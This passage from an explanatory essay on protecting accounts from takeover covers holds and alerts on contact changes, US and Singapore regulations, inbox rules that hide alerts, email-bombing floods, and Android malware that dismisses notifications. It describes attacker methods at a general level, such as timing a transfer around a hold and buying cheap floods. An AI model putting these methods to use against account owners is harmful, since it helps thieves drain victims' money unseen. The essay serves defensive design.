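If the service stores only the most recently replaced address, an intruder can remove the owner's address from storage by changing the contact address twice. The first change stores the owner's address as the old one, and the second overwrites it with the intruder's first address. Each former address therefore needs its own expiry date, and a limit on the number of stored addresses must never push out the oldest.

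Changing other settings can also keep alerts from reaching the owner. A customer may be able to turn alerts off or raise the amount above which a transfer triggers one. An intruder who raises that amount to a million dollars doesn't need to change the email address. The service should announce and hold these changes in the same way as a change of address.

Devices need a similar rule. A phone that has been signed in for two years can receive alerts, but an intruder who signs in on a new device may be able to sign that phone out. The service can make a new device wait some days before it can remove an older device or change the contact details. The older phone should still be able to remove the new device at once.

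This rule causes trouble when a thief has the owner's old phone, because the owner needs to revoke its access immediately from the new one. The service can let the new device suspend the old phone's ability to approve payments while keeping the owner's email address and other contact details on the alert list. An intruder who abuses this option can stop the owner's phone from approving payments but can't stop the alert emails.

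### A 72-hour transfer, step by step

Suppose an attacker logs in to an account with a stolen password, changes the email address 5 minutes later, and requests a transfer 5 minutes after that. The service holds transfers for 72 hours, so the money leaves 72 hours and 10 minutes after the login. The attacker does not control the owner's old mailbox, and the account has no other contact details.

This pace is realistic. The hijackers Bursztein and colleagues studied took an average of three minutes to decide whether an account was worth exploiting.

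If the service alerts only the address currently on file, the owner hears nothing. The notice of the change goes to the new address at minute 5, and so does the transfer alert at minute 10. The three-day wait then delays the attacker but doesn't help the owner.

If the service alerts both the old and new addresses, the owner gets a message about the change at minute 5 and another about the transfer at minute 10. The second leaves 72 hours to respond. If 70% of owners would notice each message in time and the misses were independent, 91% would notice at least one (1 − 0.3²). But both messages go to the same mailbox, and an owner who is away from email for the week will miss both, so the true figure is between 70% and 91%.

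With a seven-day hold on the change, the new address would take effect at 168 hours and 5 minutes. The transfer would go through almost four days before that, so the old address would get every alert about it. An attacker who doesn't wait out the hold does no better than if the service had alerted both addresses.

A patient attacker can do better by requesting the change at minute 5 and then leaving the account alone for a week. Once the new address has taken effect, they request the transfer at 168 hours and 10 minutes. The alert goes to the new address, and the money leaves at 240 hours and 10 minutes, just over ten days after the break-in. The owner's only warning is the notice of the change, sent in the first few minutes.

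The table compares the policies. The last column gives the earliest day money can leave without any transfer alert having gone to the owner.

| Policy | What reaches the owner if the attacker hurries | Earliest transfer with no transfer alert to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to the current address only | Nothing | Day 3 |
| One notice of the change to the old address | Notice of the change | Day 3 |
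| Seven-day hold on the change | Notice of the change and transfer alert | Day 10 |
| Alerts to old and new addresses for 30 days | Notice of the change and transfer alert | Day 33 |
| Seven-day hold, then both addresses for 30 days | Notice of the change and transfer alert | Day 40 |

Keeping the old address for 30 days protects better against a patient attacker than a seven-day hold does. The hold is still useful because it keeps the attacker from using the new address to reset passwords or answer the provider's questions.

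### How long the old address has to stay live

Let H be the hold on the contact change and W the wait on the transfer. Let d be the time the attacker lets pass between the change taking effect and the request for the transfer. For the owner to receive the first alert and every reminder, the old address has to keep working until the transfer goes through. Counting from the request to change the address, that means:

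time the old address stays live ≥ H + d + W

An attacker may strike as soon as the new address takes effect. With a seven-day hold on the address change and a three-day wait on the attacker's next request, the old address therefore has to keep receiving alerts for at least ten days, including three after the change. If a service drops the old address on the day the new one takes effect, an attacker who can wait a week can then make that request without the owner being alerted.

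The attacker chooses d, however, so no fixed period covers every attack. The provider has to decide how long a wait to plan for, and past cases offer some guidance. The SIM-swap fraudsters in Mozambique tried to move money within minutes. The attackers who took Perl.com waited from September until December, or about 90 days. To cover a wait that long, the provider would need to keep the old address live for 7 + 90 + 3 = 100 days.

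Sending a few more alerts to an old email address over a hundred days takes almost no effort, but the long wait is risky for an attacker, who has to keep their access for more than three months while a notice of the change sits in the owner's mailbox. The provider can also repeat that notice. It might send one on the first day, when the new address takes effect, a month after that, and before it retires the old address. If owners missed each message 30% of the time, independently, fewer than 1% would miss all four (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). In practice, an owner who misses one message is more likely to miss the others, so the true share would be higher.

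The provider could also retire an old address only after somebody confirms the change through a link sent to that address, rather than after a set time. An intruder who doesn't control the old mailbox can't do this, however long they wait. Many genuine owners will ignore the link or have lost access to the mailbox, so for them the provider would need either a long time limit or an identity check.

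Old contact details eventually become a privacy problem, because phone companies give abandoned numbers to new customers and an employer may hand a former employee's mailbox to a colleague. This is another reason to put little information in alerts. The message "Someone has requested a change to an account linked to this number" is enough to prompt the owner to log in while revealing almost nothing to a stranger.

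### The US rules for phone companies

American phone companies already have to send change notices somewhere other than the new address. The rule is 47 CFR 64.2010(f), and its text is in eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Carriers must notify customers immediately when somebody creates or changes any of the following:

- a password
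- the customer's answer to a backup security question
- an online account
- an address of record

Carriers may send the notice by voicemail or text to the customer's phone number, or by mail to the address of record. They must not send it "to the new account information" or reveal the new information in it. They can skip the notice when a customer first signs up.

An address counts as an "address of record" only after the carrier has associated it with the account for at least 30 days. If an attacker adds an address today and changes the password next week, the carrier can't treat the new address as the address of record for the second notice. The "telephone number of record" is the number of the phone service itself, not a contact number someone typed into a form.

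This works like a 30-day probation for new addresses. It is weaker than the retention rule above because an attacker can wait out the 30 days, and the regulation doesn't require carriers to keep alerting the former address after that. It also doesn't require carriers to delay the change, so although the owner learns of it promptly, the new details may already be in use.

The phone number is the weak point, because a SIM swap diverts any text sent to it. Under an order the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in November 2023 to address this, wireless companies would have to notify the customer of any request to change the SIM before making the change, according to the Federal Register. The FCC expected this timing to keep the notice from going to "the bad actor after a SIM swap has occurred".

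AT&T wanted to limit the notices to riskier requests, arguing that customers would otherwise get so many that they would stop reading them. The FCC rejected this because it saw no evidence that people change SIM cards often enough to be inundated. The same reasoning applies to banks, where most people change their email address or phone number once every few years.

The order lets companies choose how to send the notice, as long as they design it to reach the real customer. If somebody reports a phone lost, the company could email the customer or contact a backup number the customer chose earlier.

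The FCC considered requiring companies to hold SIM changes for 24 hours while the customer verified the request, but decided against it after finding that the burden outweighed the benefit. Companies may still impose a delay when they think it necessary to prevent fraud. Without a delay, a notice may arrive only moments before the phone loses service, which leaves the customer little chance to object. The notice can still help the customer act quickly to limit the damage. The FCC's order also requires companies to offer a lock that blocks SIM changes, which protects customers who turn it on even if they never see a warning.

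These requirements have been slow to take effect. According to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024), a law firm's summary, the FCC postponed compliance with the whole order in July 2024 until the White House budget office had reviewed its paperwork requirements. The FCC told companies to expect approval no earlier than late November 2024. On 4 June 2026, more than two and a half years after the FCC adopted the order, the regulations still had blank, reserved paragraphs in place of the SIM notice requirement. Under the regulations, companies also did not yet have to comply with the section on SIM changes. The older rule on changed addresses and passwords was in force.

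T-Mobile reported in November 2026 that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*. The company credited its identity checks and its protections against unauthorised SIM changes and number transfers, among other measures. If the figure is right, a text to an old number now warns T-Mobile customers much more reliably than it did four years ago. But this improvement doesn't help if an intruder has already replaced the number in the bank's records.

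### Singapore's rules for banks

Singapore has gone further by combining notices with delays. In January 2022, after a wave of phishing by text message, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (the financial regulator) and the Association of Banks in Singapore announced new security measures for online banking (MAS and ABS, 2022). Banks had two weeks to put the measures in place, according to the local news site Mothership (2022).

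Two of them deal directly with contact details. Banks had to send a notice to the customer's existing phone number or email address whenever they received a request to change either one. They were also to add safeguards such as a cooling-off period before key account changes, including new contact details, took effect. These measures cover the first two defences described above.

The banks also had to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, the software on a phone that approves logins and payments. They had to set the default threshold for transfer alerts at S$100 or lower, so that customers who had never changed the setting would be alerted to all but small transfers.

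In June 2022, MAS and ABS's *Additional Measures to Strengthen the Security of Digital Banking* (2022) announced a second round of measures and gave banks until 31 October to finish introducing them. One measure, described in The Beat Asia's *MAS, ABS Roll Out More Security Measures for Digital Banking*, was to require extra confirmation from the customer before making significant changes to an account. This helps only if the confirmation request goes to the old contact details or to a device the customer registered before the intruder gained access.

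The Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024, can make a bank liable for a victim's losses if it fails in some of these duties. One duty is to impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after somebody activates a digital token or logs in on a new device. During this period, the bank must block high-risk activities such as adding a payee or changing contact information, according to Mondaq's *Combatting Payment Account Fraud*. MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, the bank's summary of its own duties, describes the period as at least 12 hours and adds that customers get real-time alerts when high-risk activities take place.

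This rule delays the attacker's first step. An attacker who logs in on a new device at hour 0 can't replace the email address until hour 12, and until then alerts still go to the owner's real phone or mailbox. Someone who breaks in at 11 p.m. has to wait until 11 a.m., by which time most people have looked at their phones.

Twelve hours is short for an owner who is ill or travelling, and an attacker can easily wait that long. The period starts with a new device or token, so an attacker who copies a session from the owner's own computer might not trigger it, depending on how the bank recognises devices.

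The framework wouldn't make the bank pay in that case either. According to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*, it covers phishing in which the victim reveals account credentials on a fake website or app. It excludes malware scams and payments the victim authorised.

Banks later took on another duty, with an extra six months to prepare. According to *Singapore*, a note on the framework by the law firm Baker McKenzie, when scammers are rapidly draining a large sum from an account, the bank must either block the transaction until the customer confirms it, or notify the customer and hold the transaction for 24 hours.

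Blocking a payment until someone confirms it is normally safer than holding it for 24 hours, because a held payment goes through if nobody responds. But both methods depend on the bank having the owner's correct phone number. If an attacker has already replaced it, the bank will call the attacker, get confirmation and release the money, possibly sooner than under the 24-hour hold. A bank should therefore ask for confirmation only through contact details that were on the account well before the suspicious activity began.

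### Owners who have lost the old phone

People often change their contact details because the old ones have stopped working. An alert sent to a broken phone doesn't help its owner, and a seven-day hold on the change adds to their trouble. The FCC found that the vast majority of SIM change requests were legitimate, and the same is surely true of most requests to update an email address.

CTIA, the trade association for US wireless companies, opposed a 24-hour delay on SIM changes, arguing that it would leave a customer with a broken phone unable to call or text for a full day, even to reach emergency services. That harm is serious, but it comes from delaying the phone service itself. A bank that delays a change to the phone number on file doesn't cut off anyone's service, so the FCC's decision offers little guidance for banks.

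CTIA also wanted companies to decide whether a notice was worthwhile, for instance when the customer's phone was missing. The FCC refused. Fraudsters often have a reason to claim that a phone is lost or stolen, so the FCC considered this "precisely the type of situation" in which the customer should get a notice. Companies could make the change once they had sent the notice.

A service can spare genuine owners most of the inconvenience by delaying only the actions that would help an intruder. It can start sending statements and ordinary messages to the new address immediately. During the hold, it keeps the old address on the alert list and blocks large transfers, password resets through the new address and further changes to the contact details. An owner with a new phone can pay for groceries that afternoon but has to wait another week to move their savings.

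Some customers will need to move a large sum sooner, perhaps to complete a house purchase. The provider can offer them a faster route through a branch visit or a video call with an identity document. Attackers will then target the staff who check those documents, as in Mau's account of a registrar that accepted forged passports. The faster route should shorten the wait but still send the alert to the old address, since the alert doesn't inconvenience genuine customers.

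Another part of the US phone rules, on marketing consent, covers emailed notices that bounce. The carrier must send the notice again in another form before it can treat the customer as notified. A bank could do the same for a change of address. If the notice to the old mailbox bounces, the bank would try the phone number or send a letter, and start the hold only once one of them seems to have got through.

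### Old contacts in the hands of an abuser

An alert to the old address is dangerous for some owners. A person leaving an abusive partner may share a phone plan, mailbox or bank login with that partner. If they change the contact details to a private address, a notice to the old one alerts the partner to the change. A hold gives the partner several days to respond, and an option to cancel lets the partner reverse the change.

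Under the US Safe Connections Act of 2022, survivors of domestic violence and related crimes can ask a wireless carrier to move their line out of a shared account. Since 15 July 2024, carriers have not had to send the usual notice about changed account details when the change is part of such a request. The FCC's 2023 order makes a similar exception for SIM changes.

An intruder could pretend to be a survivor to avoid the notice. The main protection is an identity check, in which the carrier must try to confirm that the person uses the line, with more than one method if necessary. Survivors are often not the account holder, so the check establishes who uses the phone, regardless of who pays for it.

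The exception in the address-change rule applies only to phone carriers and only to line separations, so it doesn't help a survivor who wants to change the email address on a savings account. The 2014 Google study excluded hijackers who knew the victim personally or had physical access to the victim's devices, so it doesn't show how common these attackers are.

The rule against revealing the new details in a notice gives some protection in every case. A partner who reads the old mailbox learns that something has changed but doesn't get the survivor's new number or address. The partner's knowledge of the change may still put the survivor at risk.

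Other services could have trained staff handle these requests. After a strong identity check, the staff would immediately remove the old contact, send it nothing, and prevent it from being used to cancel changes. To limit the damage if an impostor passes the check, the service could keep its normal wait on large transfers and send alerts about them to a different contact that the customer names during the check, such as a relative or a support worker.

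The wait is a burden for somebody who needs money to leave home. Smaller withdrawals with no wait would pay for a hotel and a deposit on a flat, while an impostor would still have to wait for the rest.

The same procedure would help an owner who discovers that a stranger is reading their email. Without it, the service would warn the stranger about the new address and keep sending security alerts to the compromised mailbox for another hundred days.

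## Keeping alerts from being filtered, buried or hidden

An owner can miss an alert even when the bank sends it to the right address. An intruder with access to the mailbox may have set up a rule that deletes every email from the bank. The alert may have arrived among two thousand junk emails, or malware on the owner's phone may have dismissed the notification. In each case, the bank's records show a successful delivery.

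### Mailbox rules that hide alerts

Email services let people set rules that sort incoming mail, for example by moving newsletters to a folder. An intruder can use the same feature to delete a bank's messages, mark them as read or move them somewhere the owner never looks. These rules keep working after the intruder logs out, so even one can hide the first alert and every reminder during a three-day hold.

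Thieves used such rules in 2025 to steal wages from university employees in the United States. According to Microsoft, which calls the group Storm-2657, they broke into staff email accounts with phishing messages, some of which also captured login codes. They then created a rule that deleted emails from Workday, the employees' payroll software, including the alerts it usually sends when somebody changes an employee's payment details. They also logged in to Workday to redirect future wages to their own bank accounts.

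Redirecting an employee's salary does no harm until the next payday, so an employee who saw the email might have had days or weeks to reverse the change, which is longer than most security delays.

Proofpoint, which sells email security, reports in *Mailbox rules in O365* that it found malicious rules in about 10% of the compromised Microsoft 365 accounts it analysed from the last quarter of 2025. Intruders created the rules soon after getting in, the fastest after about five seconds. Software almost certainly created that one, and Proofpoint notes that attackers can create rules in hundreds of accounts at once.

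The share of missed alerts may be lower than 10%, because some of these rules hide only business correspondence and others forward mail without hiding it, like the forwarding rules in 15% of the hijacked Google accounts from 2012. But a thief waiting out a held transfer has more reason to hide mail than a spammer does, and one who is watching the inbox can delete a single alert by hand, so 10% is probably too low for takeovers aimed at a held action.

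One of Proofpoint's cases shows that rules can also defeat checks by colleagues. An intruder took over an accounting specialist's account and created a rule that archived any email with "FW: Payment Receipt" in the subject line. The intruder then sent a malicious attachment under that subject to 45 people in the same organisation. If any of them replied to ask whether the email was genuine, the specialist would not see the question.

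The chief executive's assistant opened the attachment, and the intruder took over the assistant's account too. A second rule archived emails about "Payroll enrollment", the subject the intruder used in a fraudulent request to the company's payroll specialist. Proofpoint describes this as an attempt and doesn't report that any money moved. To confirm the request, the specialist would have had to phone, because the rule would have archived an emailed question.

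Rules also survive a password change. An owner who notices the intrusion and picks a new password may assume the mailbox is safe while the rule goes on deleting alerts. The owner also has to delete the rule, end every open session and remove any login device the intruder added. Storm-2657 registered its own phone numbers to receive victims' login codes. Mail services could show owners their active rules whenever they reset a password.

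Malicious rules are often easy to recognise once somebody looks. The five most common rule names in Proofpoint's data consisted entirely of full stops or semicolons, and together made up over 40% of the total. Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious inbox manipulation rules*, a guide for security staff, recommends looking for rules that delete all incoming mail, rules that pick out messages containing words such as "phish" or "suspicious email", and rules that mark messages as read and move them to a little-used folder such as RSS.

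A rule that deletes all incoming email is the least dangerous of these rules for a held transfer, because the owner will soon wonder why email has stopped. Proofpoint found such rules mainly at universities, in accounts that attackers wanted for sending a quick burst of spam. An owner is less likely to notice a rule that deletes only the bank's messages, because the rest of the inbox looks normal.

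### Checking who makes a rule

A mail service can treat adding a new rule as a risky action. Gmail began doing this in 2023, according to Google's *Stronger protection for additional sensitive actions taken in Gmail* (2023). Google assesses the session whenever somebody creates, edits or imports a filter (Gmail's name for a rule) or adds a forwarding address. If the session looks risky, the person has to pass a second check, such as entering a login code. If they fail or give up, Google sends a "Critical security alert" to the owner's trusted devices.

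This could stop a script that creates a rule five seconds after breaking in, provided Google judges the session risky. An intruder working through malware on the owner's computer may look like the owner to Google. An intruder who has registered a phone for login codes, as Storm-2657 did, could also pass the check. The service should therefore accept only a login method that was on the account well before the session began.

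The feature inconveniences genuine users who look unusual, perhaps because they are travelling. Google paused the rollout for almost three weeks in September 2023 to evaluate "performance and quality". The feature didn't cover people who sign in to Gmail through another company's login system, as employees of large organisations often do.

Mail services could go further and delay new rules, as the previous section proposed for new contact details. A rule that deletes messages, archives them or marks them as read would take effect only after 24 hours, and the service would announce it on every device where the owner was signed in. An intruder who created the rule right after breaking in and requested a transfer ten minutes later could not use it to hide the first alert or any reminder sent before the 24 hours were up. Genuine users would lose very little, since the newsletters they wanted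 to filter would reach the inbox for just one more day.

### What a delivery receipt shows

When a bank emails an alert, the delivery receipt records only that the owner's mail server accepted the message. If a mailbox rule then deletes the alert, the bank's log still shows it as delivered. A bank could therefore record 99% of its alerts as delivered during a wave of account takeovers even if no owner saw one.

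Read receipts are also weak evidence that the owner has seen an alert. Some senders put a small image in the email and record when a mail program loads it, but it also loads when an intruder opens the email, and some mail programs load images automatically. On a phone, a receipt for a text message or app notification shows only that the handset received it, even if malware removed it a moment later.

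Rules that hide alerts can greatly reduce the owner's chances of stopping an attack. In the first section's made-up example, 90% of alerts arrived and owners stopped about 60% of attacks. If rules hide 10% of the delivered alerts, owners stop about 54% of attacks, and if every thief uses a rule, they stop none. The bank would still measure a 90% delivery rate in both cases.

A bank gets better evidence that the owner has seen an alert when the owner does something an intruder in the mailbox can't, such as acknowledging the alert from a phone registered months earlier. If no acknowledgement comes within, say, 12 hours, the bank can call or send a text. It has to pay staff to make the calls, and many calls will go to genuine customers who didn't bother to respond.

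### Floods of junk mail

An attacker who can't get into the mailbox may still be able to bury the alert using only the victim's email address. In email bombing, a program enters the address into thousands of sign-up forms for newsletters and online accounts, and each website sends a message. MITRE's *Email Bombing* (2025), an entry in the American nonprofit's catalogue of attack techniques, notes that this can divert attention from security alerts.

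In *Subscription Bombing*, Payer and Wüest (2026) analysed 24 floods that hit medium-sized and large European organisations between October and December 2024. The average flood contained 1,957 emails and arrived at 1,516 an hour, in accounts that normally received fewer than ten an hour. The largest delivered 4,847 emails in under two hours.

Security Magazine's *New research identifies, analyzes an email bombing attack* (2025) describes a smaller flood that arrived at a similar pace in February 2025. One person received more than 150 emails from 107 domains in less than five minutes, and all of them got past the organisation's email filter.

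Spam filters have trouble catching flood emails because they are genuine messages from reputable companies and contain no malicious links. Payer and Wüest examined two floods within one company and found that Microsoft 365 had rated over 70% of the emails as not spam, so by default those emails would have gone to the inbox.

The timing of the floods is also bad for owners. Half came on a Friday, and 80% began in the morning. If a thief requests a transfer on Friday morning under cover of a flood, a 72-hour hold ends on Monday morning. An owner who doesn't read work email at weekends will be away from the mailbox for most of that time.

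Payer and Wüest cite a victim in 2024 who found, among a flood of unwanted emails, a receipt for an iPhone that somebody else had bought with the victim's card details. They also report that attackers use email floods to hide password resets, though there is often little evidence for any particular motive. In the two floods they studied most closely, they suspected that the attackers had planned to follow up with a fake technical support call.

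The security firm Fortra was still tracking such calls in November 2026. Its *Mail Bombing as a Pretext* describes attacks in which someone posing as IT support contacts the victim on Microsoft Teams as the flood of email peaks. Victims who accept help may give the caller control of their computer, including any open bank sessions. These scams also make it harder for a bank to reach a flooded customer by phone, because the customer has good reason to distrust anyone who calls about the problem.

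#### Outlasting the flood

The averages suggest that a typical flood lasts a little over an hour. Repeating the alert works well against a flood that short. Owners can easily miss an alert sent during the flood, but a reminder the next day should arrive among far fewer emails, even if some newsletters are still coming.

A thief can pay for a longer flood of emails. Payer and Wüest examined a service that sold floods lasting up to 31 days, at 75 to 3,000 emails an hour, for as little as $1 per thousand emails. At that price, flooding an inbox for a whole 72-hour hold would cost about $5 at the lowest sending rate (5,400 emails) and about $109 at the average rate they measured (about 109,000 emails), far less than a thief would gain by stealing a house deposit.

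The cheap flood would be much less effective, though. When Payer and Wüest tested the service on their own mailboxes, only 24% of the emails in the larger trial reached the inbox. At 75 emails an hour, about 18 would get through each hour, roughly twice a normal day's traffic for the victims they studied. An owner could probably still find an alert among them, especially if the bank sent several.

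Very large floods of email can also fill a mailbox or push it over a limit, causing the server to reject all new mail. In that case, the bank's log records the failure, and the bank can try another channel or resend the alert later.

#### Filters for floods

Mail services have started to detect floods by the sudden rise in volume. *Protection Against Email Bombs with Microsoft Defender for Office 365* (Gandhi, 2025) describes a filter that Microsoft began introducing in May 2025 and turned on by default. The filter tracks how much mail arrives from different sources over time, considers each sender's history, and moves the flood to the Junk folder. Messages from addresses on the owner's safe-sender list still go to the inbox.

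Gandhi reported that the filter blocked 20,000 to 30,000 "mail bombs" a day across 200 to 300 users. If each is one message, that is about 100 per user per day, far fewer than in the average flood that Payer and Wüest measured. Microsoft's customers may face smaller floods, or the filter may catch only part of each one. One customer commented under the announcement that the filter had missed two attacks and a related warning had come eight hours late. A delay that long would leave 64 hours of a 72-hour hold, but only four hours of a 12-hour hold.

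This kind of filter may also send the alert itself to Junk, particularly if the owner is new to the bank and the bank has not emailed that mailbox before. Owners can reduce the risk by adding their bank to their safe-sender list in advance.

Payer and Wüest suggest several other measures, including limits on mail from new senders and labels for known ones. Labels seem especially useful for alerts, because they would make a bank that has written to the owner for years stand out from two thousand new senders. Automatic unsubscribing helps less, because only about a third of the emails in the two floods had an unsubscribe link in the header, and many were account confirmations or password resets, which usually can't be unsubscribed from.

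Owners whose inboxes are flooded should search for messages from their bank, email provider and domain registrar before deleting anything. Payer and Wüest estimate that deleting and unsubscribing from 1,000 emails takes about 113 minutes, and they warn that deleting in bulk can remove legitimate messages.

### Letting some messages past the rules

A mail service could exempt certain security messages from the owner's filtering rules, so that a bank's alert would reach the inbox even if an intruder had added a rule to hide it. The exemption would also have to cover the blocked-sender list, since an intruder could otherwise block the bank. The intruder could still delete the alert by hand, so the service would also have to keep a copy for a few days on a page that nobody using the mailbox could clear.

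One objection is that spammers would try to get onto the list of exempt senders and criminals would imitate those already on it. The two email floods that Payer and Wüest examined closely contained 126 account-reset emails among 1,718 messages, mostly from lifestyle and food websites. The attackers had opened many of the accounts themselves and then requested password resets. If mail services exempted everything that looked like a security message, attackers could fill the inbox with exempt messages.

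Checking that the sender is genuine doesn't solve this. In the same two floods, about 92% of the emails passed a test of whether the sending server was allowed to send mail for its domain. MITRE recommends such tests against email bombing but adds that legitimate sources may need further filtering. Storm-2657 sent phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses from 11 real university accounts, so exempting a whole university domain from filtering could have let the phishing through too.

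The objection is much weaker against a narrow exemption that only stops the owner's rules from hiding messages the mail service's spam filter has already accepted. A spammer would gain little from that, because few people write rules against spam that never reaches them.

The service could also limit the exemption to banks and other institutions where the owner has confirmed having an account, and to one address that each institution uses only for alerts about held actions. To deter institutions from labelling advertising as security alerts, the service could suspend the exemption of any institution that sent more than a few such messages a week, and warn the owner.

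A criminal could still register a domain that looks like the bank's and send fake alerts from it. These wouldn't qualify for the exemption, but they might reach the inbox as ordinary mail. If the mail service visibly marked exempt messages, owners might learn to look for the mark, although some wouldn't notice when it was missing.

The service would have to run the list, check institutions and handle disputes. The exemption would also take away some of the owner's control over the mailbox, but that seems acceptable for a handful of messages a year. It would also stop an AI assistant that sorts the owner's mail from filing an alert where the owner won't see it.

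### Phone malware that hides notifications

Android lets an app read and dismiss other apps' notifications if the user gives it permission. Smartwatch apps need this permission to copy notifications to the watch. MITRE's *Access Notifications* (2019) explains that malware can use it to remove an alert before the owner notices. Malware can also press the buttons inside a notification, so a bank should never put an "approve" button there. A "cancel" button is much safer because a thief has no reason to press it.

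Criminals can rent malware with this ability. Zimperium's *Fantasy Hub* (2025) describes a program that its makers sell by subscription on Russian-language channels, with instructions and videos for inexperienced buyers. It poses as a Google Play update and asks to be the phone's default texting app, which gives it access to the owner's texts. It also has commands to delete notifications and reply to them.

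In December 2025, the security firm Group-IB reported on Wonderland, malware that criminals were spreading through Telegram in Uzbekistan. It steals text messages and can temporarily hide notifications, which Group-IB says suppresses login codes and security alerts during a fraud. It can also run the short dialling codes that control a phone line, including those that forward calls, so a bank that phoned the owner after getting no response to an alert could reach the thief instead.

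Some malware silences the phone instead. BankBot-YNRK, analysed in CYFIRMA's *Investigation Report* (2025), sets the volume of ringtones and notifications to zero as soon as it starts, and can also forward calls. An owner who picks up the phone may still see the alert on the screen, so repeated alerts have some chance of working against muting, but much less against malware that deletes every copy.

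These findings come from security companies that analyzed the malware, so they show what the programs can do but not how often they have hidden a bank's alert. CYFIRMA's analysts, for example, received no further commands from the attackers' server while they were watching. Group-IB gives some idea of the scale of the wider crime, estimating that a single group in the region made more than $2 million in 2025, based on figures the group posted on Telegram.

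Phone makers have blocked some of these methods. The BankBot-YNRK malware tricks the owner into turning on its accessibility service, a feature meant for people with disabilities that lets an app read the screen and press buttons. It then uses this service to grant itself other permissions. According to CYFIRMA, this works on Android 13 and earlier, but Android 14 requires the user to grant permissions directly. Updating to Android 14 therefore helps defend against this method, though many older phones can't run it.

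In early 2026 Google was testing a stricter option in Android's Advanced Protection Mode, which would block apps that aren't accessibility tools from using the accessibility service and withdraw the permission from those that already had it, according to Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026). Some customisation and automation apps would stop working properly as a result. The mode is also opt-in, as The Hacker News' *Android 17 Blocks Non-Accessibility Apps from Accessibility API to Prevent Malware Abuse* (2026) notes, so it protects only people who have thought about the risk beforehand.

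Owners can check the phone's settings for apps with notification access and remove any they don't recognise. A volume setting that keeps returning to zero, or call forwarding that the owner never turned on, is a strong sign of tampering.

For the provider, malware with this much control is much like the "unlocked phone" case in the earlier table of compromises, so the alert has to reach the owner on another device or by post.

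### Notices that stay on the screen

A bank can also show the alert inside the account. A banner reading "Transfer of £20,000 pending until Thursday" would appear on the website and in every signed-in app until the hold ended. Deleting the email or dismissing the phone notification would not remove the banner.

The intruder's session would show the same banner, so closing it there must not close it anywhere else. On an infected phone, malware such as BankBot-YNRK may hide the banner, because it can cover the whole screen with its own message, but the banner would still appear on the owner's laptop.

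The main limitation is that the owner has to open the account during the hold. If someone visits at random times, on average once every T days, the chance of at least one visit during a wait of W days is:

P(visit) = 1 − e^(−W/T)

For a three-day wait, this gives a daily visitor about a 95% chance of seeing the banner, a weekly visitor 35% and a monthly visitor 10%. Lengthening the wait to seven days raises the weekly visitor's chance to 63%. Banners therefore suit current accounts and work email much better than pensions or domain names, which owners may not look at for months.

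Repeated emails help with some of the same problem, but not when a mailbox rule is deleting them. It is better for a bank to keep one recognisable email address and send the next reminder outside the mailbox. Changing the address and subject of each email might get past the rule, but it would make the bank's real alerts look like scams.

Employers could do this for payroll. After the university thefts, a Workday spokesperson quoted by The Record encouraged customers to "add extra steps around sensitive changes like payroll". A payroll office could text the employee on a number that had been on file for months and wait for a reply before paying into the new account. The text would have reached employees whose email alerts were deleted, though the check would take some staff time and occasionally delay a genuine employee's change.

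The table sets out what each defence costs and how a provider or owner might find out that it has failed.

| Defence | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra check before a new rule takes effect | Genuine users sometimes have to prove their identity | The mailbox contains a rule the owner didn't create |
| Security messages exempt from rules | The mail service has to maintain a list of senders | The saved copy exists but the inbox has no alert |
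| Notice in every signed-in session | Clutter, and no benefit if the owner doesn't log in | No session older than the request has displayed it |
| Repeated alerts | Owners may start to ignore them | Several alerts show as delivered but nobody acknowledges them |
| Second channel outside the mailbox | Staff time, postage and more personal data to protect | The owner confirms a text or call but never saw the emails |

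The last sign is also the most useful during an attack. If an owner answers a text but can't find any of three delivered emails, an intruder is probably in the mailbox. The bank should then stop relying on email for that customer until someone has checked the mailbox's filtering rules.

To test for these failures, a provider's staff can open a test account, create a rule that deletes the provider's alerts, request a transfer and see whether anything else reaches the account holder before the money leaves.

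## Making sure the owner can respond in time

In 2025 an intruder took over the X (formerly Twitter) account of Fly.io, a cloud computing company. Staff knew within 45 seconds but needed about 15 hours to get the account back.

According to the company's post *Kurt Got Got*, its chief executive, Kurt Mackey, received what looked like an alert from X about one of the company's posts. He logged in on a fake page, which gave the intruder the password. Several staff then received, at the same moment, a genuine email alert that the account now had an unfamiliar address.

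Staff suspected that malware had infected someone's computer, so they cut off access for everyone who had recently looked up the password, then asked questions. Mackey worked out what had happened seconds into the phone call. Staff also reset the password, but the intruder had already ended every other session and set up new two-factor authentication, which only X could undo. Meanwhile, the intruder used the account to advertise a fake cryptocurrency giveaway.

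In this case the alert arrived and the owner noticed it almost at once, but couldn't stop the change because X had already applied the new settings. If X had held the change of address for a day and put a cancel button in the email, Fly.io's staff would have had plenty of time to stop it.

Fly.io considers 15 hours normal for this kind of reset. If a bank took that long to act on an objection, a customer who objected one minute into a 12-hour hold would still lose the money. For the owner to stop an action:

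wait > time to notice + time to stop

A service can cut the time to stop to a few seconds. It has much less control over how soon the owner notices.

### How quickly owners react

Bursztein and colleagues studied a random sample of 5,000 hijacked Google accounts that their owners recovered in November 2012. Owners reclaimed 22% of them within one hour and 50% within 13 hours. The researchers credit the fastest recoveries to Google's notices, which went to a phone or a second email address where possible.

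The times run from when Google's software flagged the account as hijacked to when the owner began the recovery process. The figures therefore measure reaction time better than the time needed to regain control. They exclude the time the intruder spent in the account before Google flagged it, as well as owners who never got their accounts back. If a quarter of owners never did (an invented figure), the shares of all victims would fall to about 17% within an hour and 38% within 13 hours.

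Some of these owners also had a hint that something was wrong, because their password had stopped working or Google had disabled the account. A thief waiting for a held transfer might not give the owner such a hint. But the data are 14 years old, and more people now have email on their phones.

In a more recent comparison, Alashwali, Mysuru Chandrashekar and colleagues surveyed 150 American victims of card fraud for *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024). Among those who discovered the fraud through an alert and remembered the timing, 70% knew within an hour of the transaction. Among those who found it on a statement, 39% reported knowing that quickly, but the researchers suspect that some of them misread the question and that the true share is lower.

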